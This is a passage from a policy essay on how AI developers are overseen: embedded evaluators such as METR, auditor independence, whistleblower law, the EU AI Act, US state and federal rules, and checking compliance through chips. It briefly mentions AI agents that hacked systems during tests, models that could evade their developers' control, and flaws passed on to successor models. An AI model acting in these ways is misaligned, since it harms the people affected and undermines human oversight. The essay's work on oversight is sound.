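METR has none of these powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic published its terms in October, after Gyges wrote, but they still depend on Anthropic's willingness to keep METR there. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn down its examiners, Anthropic was able to decline in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

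If Anthropic ended METR's inspection, METR could announce it, and journalists and legislators would ask why. The arrangement can't stop Anthropic from ending the inspection, but it makes it hard for Anthropic to do so quietly. An arrangement with a fixed end date gives less warning, because a company that declines to renew it can say that the pilot is over.

Evaluators such as METR have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can warn the public directly. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors have to trust the regulator to act on them, and that trust is sometimes misplaced. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. On average, though, supervision seems to help. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner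 and Plosser (2020) found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans without growing more slowly.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

An evaluator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

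The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, they allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent agencies then visited some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks more closely.

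Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't fully explain the difference.

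The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator. Honest reports probably helped because the regulator read them and had the power to close plants.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI model is dangerous. But the experiment suggests that refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Anthropic thinks an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR took no money, but Anthropic still chose it, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. A public body could assign evaluators instead, and have a second team repeat a sample of the first team's tests. The second team would need to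 see the same evidence, including whatever the company had redacted.

### Staff who can speak safely

Employees can often spot problems that evaluators miss and logs don't show, because they know what normal practice looks like. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because they had spoken up.

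If six people at the payments firm know that the director has let most payments bypass review, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 74%. If each becomes half as likely to speak, that chance falls to 47%. Firing one person for talking could have that effect, because the others would hear about it the same day.

An employer can also use money to keep staff silent. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms.

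### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

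The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still send it something he shouldn't. But a company that wanted to silence a critic could also look for a breach of a confidentiality rule, since people who handle sensitive material every day will sometimes break one. An independent person could help settle the matter by reading the investigation and checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

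The case does show that the company decides which conversations with an evaluator are legitimate and can dismiss people it thinks got this wrong. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, a cautious employee may now say less to METR. Apollo's November agreement includes a list of pre-approved staff, which gives the people on it more certainty that they may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it will tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which defeats the purpose of going to Apollo if the employee's concern is about a manager.

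### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They may also report violations of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report that her company is quietly ignoring one.

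A developer may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly.

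The protection applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include embedded evaluators. The section also does not cover an engineer who discovers a disabled monitor but has no responsibility for safety risks. California's general whistleblower law covers all kinds of employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking to public bodies or people inside the company.

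A federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who lost her job for making a report could get it back, with double her lost pay. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

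Rewarding whistleblowers may lead to more reports than only protecting them. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But an AI company that removes a safeguard may not have taken any money from the government, so an employee who reports it may have no recovered money to share.

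The Grassley bill protects reports to federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company, so it would not cover a conversation with METR either. AI companies could fill this gap without waiting for new laws by giving every employee a contractual right to speak to embedded evaluators in private. An employee dismissed for using that right could sue the company.

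## Laws that make every developer keep the same oversight

An AI company that gives its staff a contractual right to speak to evaluators can leave that right out of next year's contracts. While it offers the right, it also takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. A law can solve both problems, because the company can't repeal it and its competitors have to obey it too.

In the two-firm game, a law imposes the same expected penalty, d·F, on either firm for dropping review. If the penalty is large enough, both firms keep review, and their directors don't have to trust each other as long as they both expect the inspector to do her job. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on trading checks worked this way.

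But legislators also feel competitive pressure, especially when they fear that foreign companies will take the lead, and they can weaken or postpone a law because of it. The main rules on advanced AI differ in what they require and in how easy they are to undo.

| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Largest fine | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee, and assign competent overseers | Mostly national regulators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
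| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | State legislature and governor, or Congress |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State legislature and governor, or Congress |
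| US pre-release framework | Give the government early access to models | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | The president |

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the Act would let the payments firm end its review. If the firm also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would be high-risk.

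The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities can arrest someone because of a false match, as happened in Detroit.

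Deployers have fewer duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator.

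Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't have to carry them out. A court might disagree, because deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 refers to their freedom to organise staff "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. On either reading, the Act sets no minimum time for a decision. If a trained recruiter with full authority confirms each of the agent's rejections in ten seconds, her employer can argue that it has complied.

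### Does the Act assume that oversight works?

Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies to the EU AI Act, which relies on people to catch errors without evidence that they can. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that its remedy is adequate. It only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias. But the bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and organisation, which the provider doesn't control. A breach would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have chosen.

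Defenders of the Act can reply that it relies on more than human oversight. Article 14 directs that oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. A regulator could also read the word "effectively" as requiring the provider to prove that oversight works. The provider might then have to plant errors in test cases and report how many of them trained reviewers caught, which would supply the evidence that critics find missing.

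The reply is reasonable, but its success depends on the technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias. Gardhouse and colleagues are less hopeful, reporting that the body writing the standards draws most of its members from industry and that the standard on accuracy specifies how to measure it but sets no minimum. A similar standard for oversight would give providers a way to count missed errors but no limit on how many are acceptable.

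### A law postponed before it began

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that the standards and the national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

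That is a fair reason, since companies can't easily meet standards that aren't finished. But slow work on the standards delayed the law, and most of the people writing them come from the industry it regulates. There is no sign that they were slow on purpose. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, so late standards will no longer delay the duties unless legislators vote for another postponement.

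The delay also lets more systems escape the rules indefinitely. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model. The delay gives providers another 12 to 16 months to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so many exemptions may not last long, but the exemption gives providers a reason to avoid safety improvements that would count as significant changes.

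The amendment weakened a requirement that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now only have to support the development of that understanding, although competent oversight depends on it. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right when it states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

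The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to approve the amendment. They adopted it less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. Requiring both to approve it gave the original dates little protection because both were responding to the same missing standards and complaints from business.

### The Commission's powers over advanced models

The postponement did not affect the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The law firm WSGR notes that the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover.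 The Next Web points out that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

For a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. If the Commission catches one breach in four, the expected fine is at most €150 million, which wouldn't deter a company that saves more than that by leaving out a safeguard. Losing all its European customers could cost the company far more, so the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

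The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and expects to use formal powers only where these are not enough. Talks can still solve the commitment problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if a provider offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The provider then can't withdraw the safeguard on its own when a rival releases a riskier model, as it could if the promise were only in its own safety framework.

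The Digital Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that does this work. For the AI products it supervises, including many that companies build on their own models, its officials can enter offices, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. These powers resemble those of bank examiners, and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable powers.

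The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to work on general-purpose models by 2030.

The Act may soon have its first big case. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, over hacks their agents carried out during tests. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) mentions lawyers who think this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. If the lawyers are right, the Act is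 weakest inside the companies, where some of the worst lapses in oversight have occurred.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California and New York let developers write most of their own rules and hold them to those rules. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects some whistleblowers.

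New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The legislature passed a much tougher version in June 2025, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with text modelled on SB 53, which has no such prohibition.

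Both laws make it riskier for a developer to quietly ignore its safety framework. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine means little to a company with billions in revenue, but evidence presented in court could be very embarrassing.

The laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can easily check a promise that two people from outside a project will review every test for dangerous capabilities, but not a promise of "appropriate review". SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

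Anthropic's behaviour fits this concern but doesn't prove it. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Eight weeks after the law took effect, it dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy as well. Anthropic gave other reasons, and competition explains the change at least as well as the law does. Still, few corporate lawyers would recommend making an unconditional promise that a state can enforce if the law would accept a vaguer one.

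These laws probably make companies more likely to follow through on the modest commitments they already intend to keep, but discourage them from making ambitious ones. A legal minimum, such as outside review of every framework, would give companies less reason to be vague because it would apply no matter what their frameworks said.

Similar laws in two large states give oversight some protection, since a developer that persuaded California to repeal SB 53 would still face New York's law. But Congress can override both at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would do so for three years. President Trump can't repeal state laws himself, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

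### Oversight by executive discretion

The US government has no federal statute like these, but it still held back models in 2026. A June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

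This kind of oversight is fast, and officials can use it against a danger that no legislator foresaw. Export controls suit it well because the Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, as it did to Nvidia for its AI chips in 2022. Congress has also exempted most such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

An official who can block a model by letter can also release it that way, and outsiders may never learn why. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was still keeping details of its framework secret. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model came back because it had become safer or because its developer had lobbied well. When the government forced the withdrawal, it was also fighting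 Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude, so the company's supporters had reason to be suspicious even if the decision was purely about safety.

Case-by-case decisions don't remove competitive pressure either. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, while OpenAI could still release its model to some customers. A developer that can't count on equal treatment has more to gain from influence in Washington than from better safeguards.

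A president can also revoke an executive order without anyone else's consent. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next president could end the current framework just as easily.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

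A compulsory wait between generations of AI is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor before anyone noticed. The wait would give evaluators time to find the flaw while people still understood the system that had it.

Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The difference between those 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei would require of every developer is a rough measure of how much caution one company thinks it can exercise alone. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

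*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry obtains regulation that serves its own interests, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related concern in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition.

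The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and evaluators burden small companies more, because a yearly cost of €20 million is 0.1% of a €20 billion turnover but 10% of a €200 million one. An exemption for small developers could fix that. The wait restricts the companies with the strongest models first, and those further behind could use the time to catch up. The wait helps the leader mainly if its closest rivals have to wait as long. A rule can also benefit both the company that wants it and everyone else. Goldman Sachs had a commercial interest in the rule on trading checks, and trading still became cheaper for others.

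A draft bill that Anthropic privately showed to lawmakers gives critics better evidence. Politico published it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition is weak because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, as the polluting factories in Gujarat could.

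*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A high threshold in a statute could leave officials with less freedom than they used in June. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November plan is tougher in at least one respect, because it would let the government intervene during training.

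Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Until Congress acts, developers might try to make their own agreement. This is risky because US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include a pact to delay better products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

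Companies' public support for regulation is a weak basis for an antitrust case against them, because US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law. A private agreement to hold back models for 75 days would be much riskier legally, even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

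Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because executives allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily start discussing prices too.

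Companies can still slow down if each decides to on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did in the summer of 2026, but either can speed up again without warning the other. A law gives them more certainty. It also removes the antitrust problem, because companies that all wait the 75 days a statute requires have not made an agreement with each other.

### Rules that stop at the border

The EU's rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid them by keeping a model off the European market, and a model that only its researchers in California use may never reach that market. An American law would bind most of the leading developers, but not their Chinese competitors.

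Governments therefore face the two-firm game themselves, with no higher authority to inspect them or impose F. Each can punish cheating only by resuming the race. As with firms that compete for years, this threat works if the other side discovers the cheating quickly, before it produces a decisive lead.

Both governments have shown some interest in cooperating. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. A hotline would help after an accident, but neither side could use it to check whether the other was keeping a promise.

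The most developed ideas for checking compliance concern computer chips, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and developers would have to show that the snapshots came from training runs they had declared. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

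That calculation leaves out chips that are not on the register. Iraq accepted international inspections of its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agreement would need to track chips from the factory onwards and look for hidden data centres, perhaps by their electricity use. Its limits would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips.

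Human oversight is much harder to verify than a training run. Inspectors checking a 75-day wait would have to know which model each group of computers was running and whether its work contributed to a successor. To check that reviewers read what they approve, inspectors might have to plant errors in the work under review at a rival country's most secret laboratory. Each government would also worry that the inspectors were there to steal its models. An early agreement is therefore more likely to limit the size and timing of large training runs and leave human review to each country's own laws.
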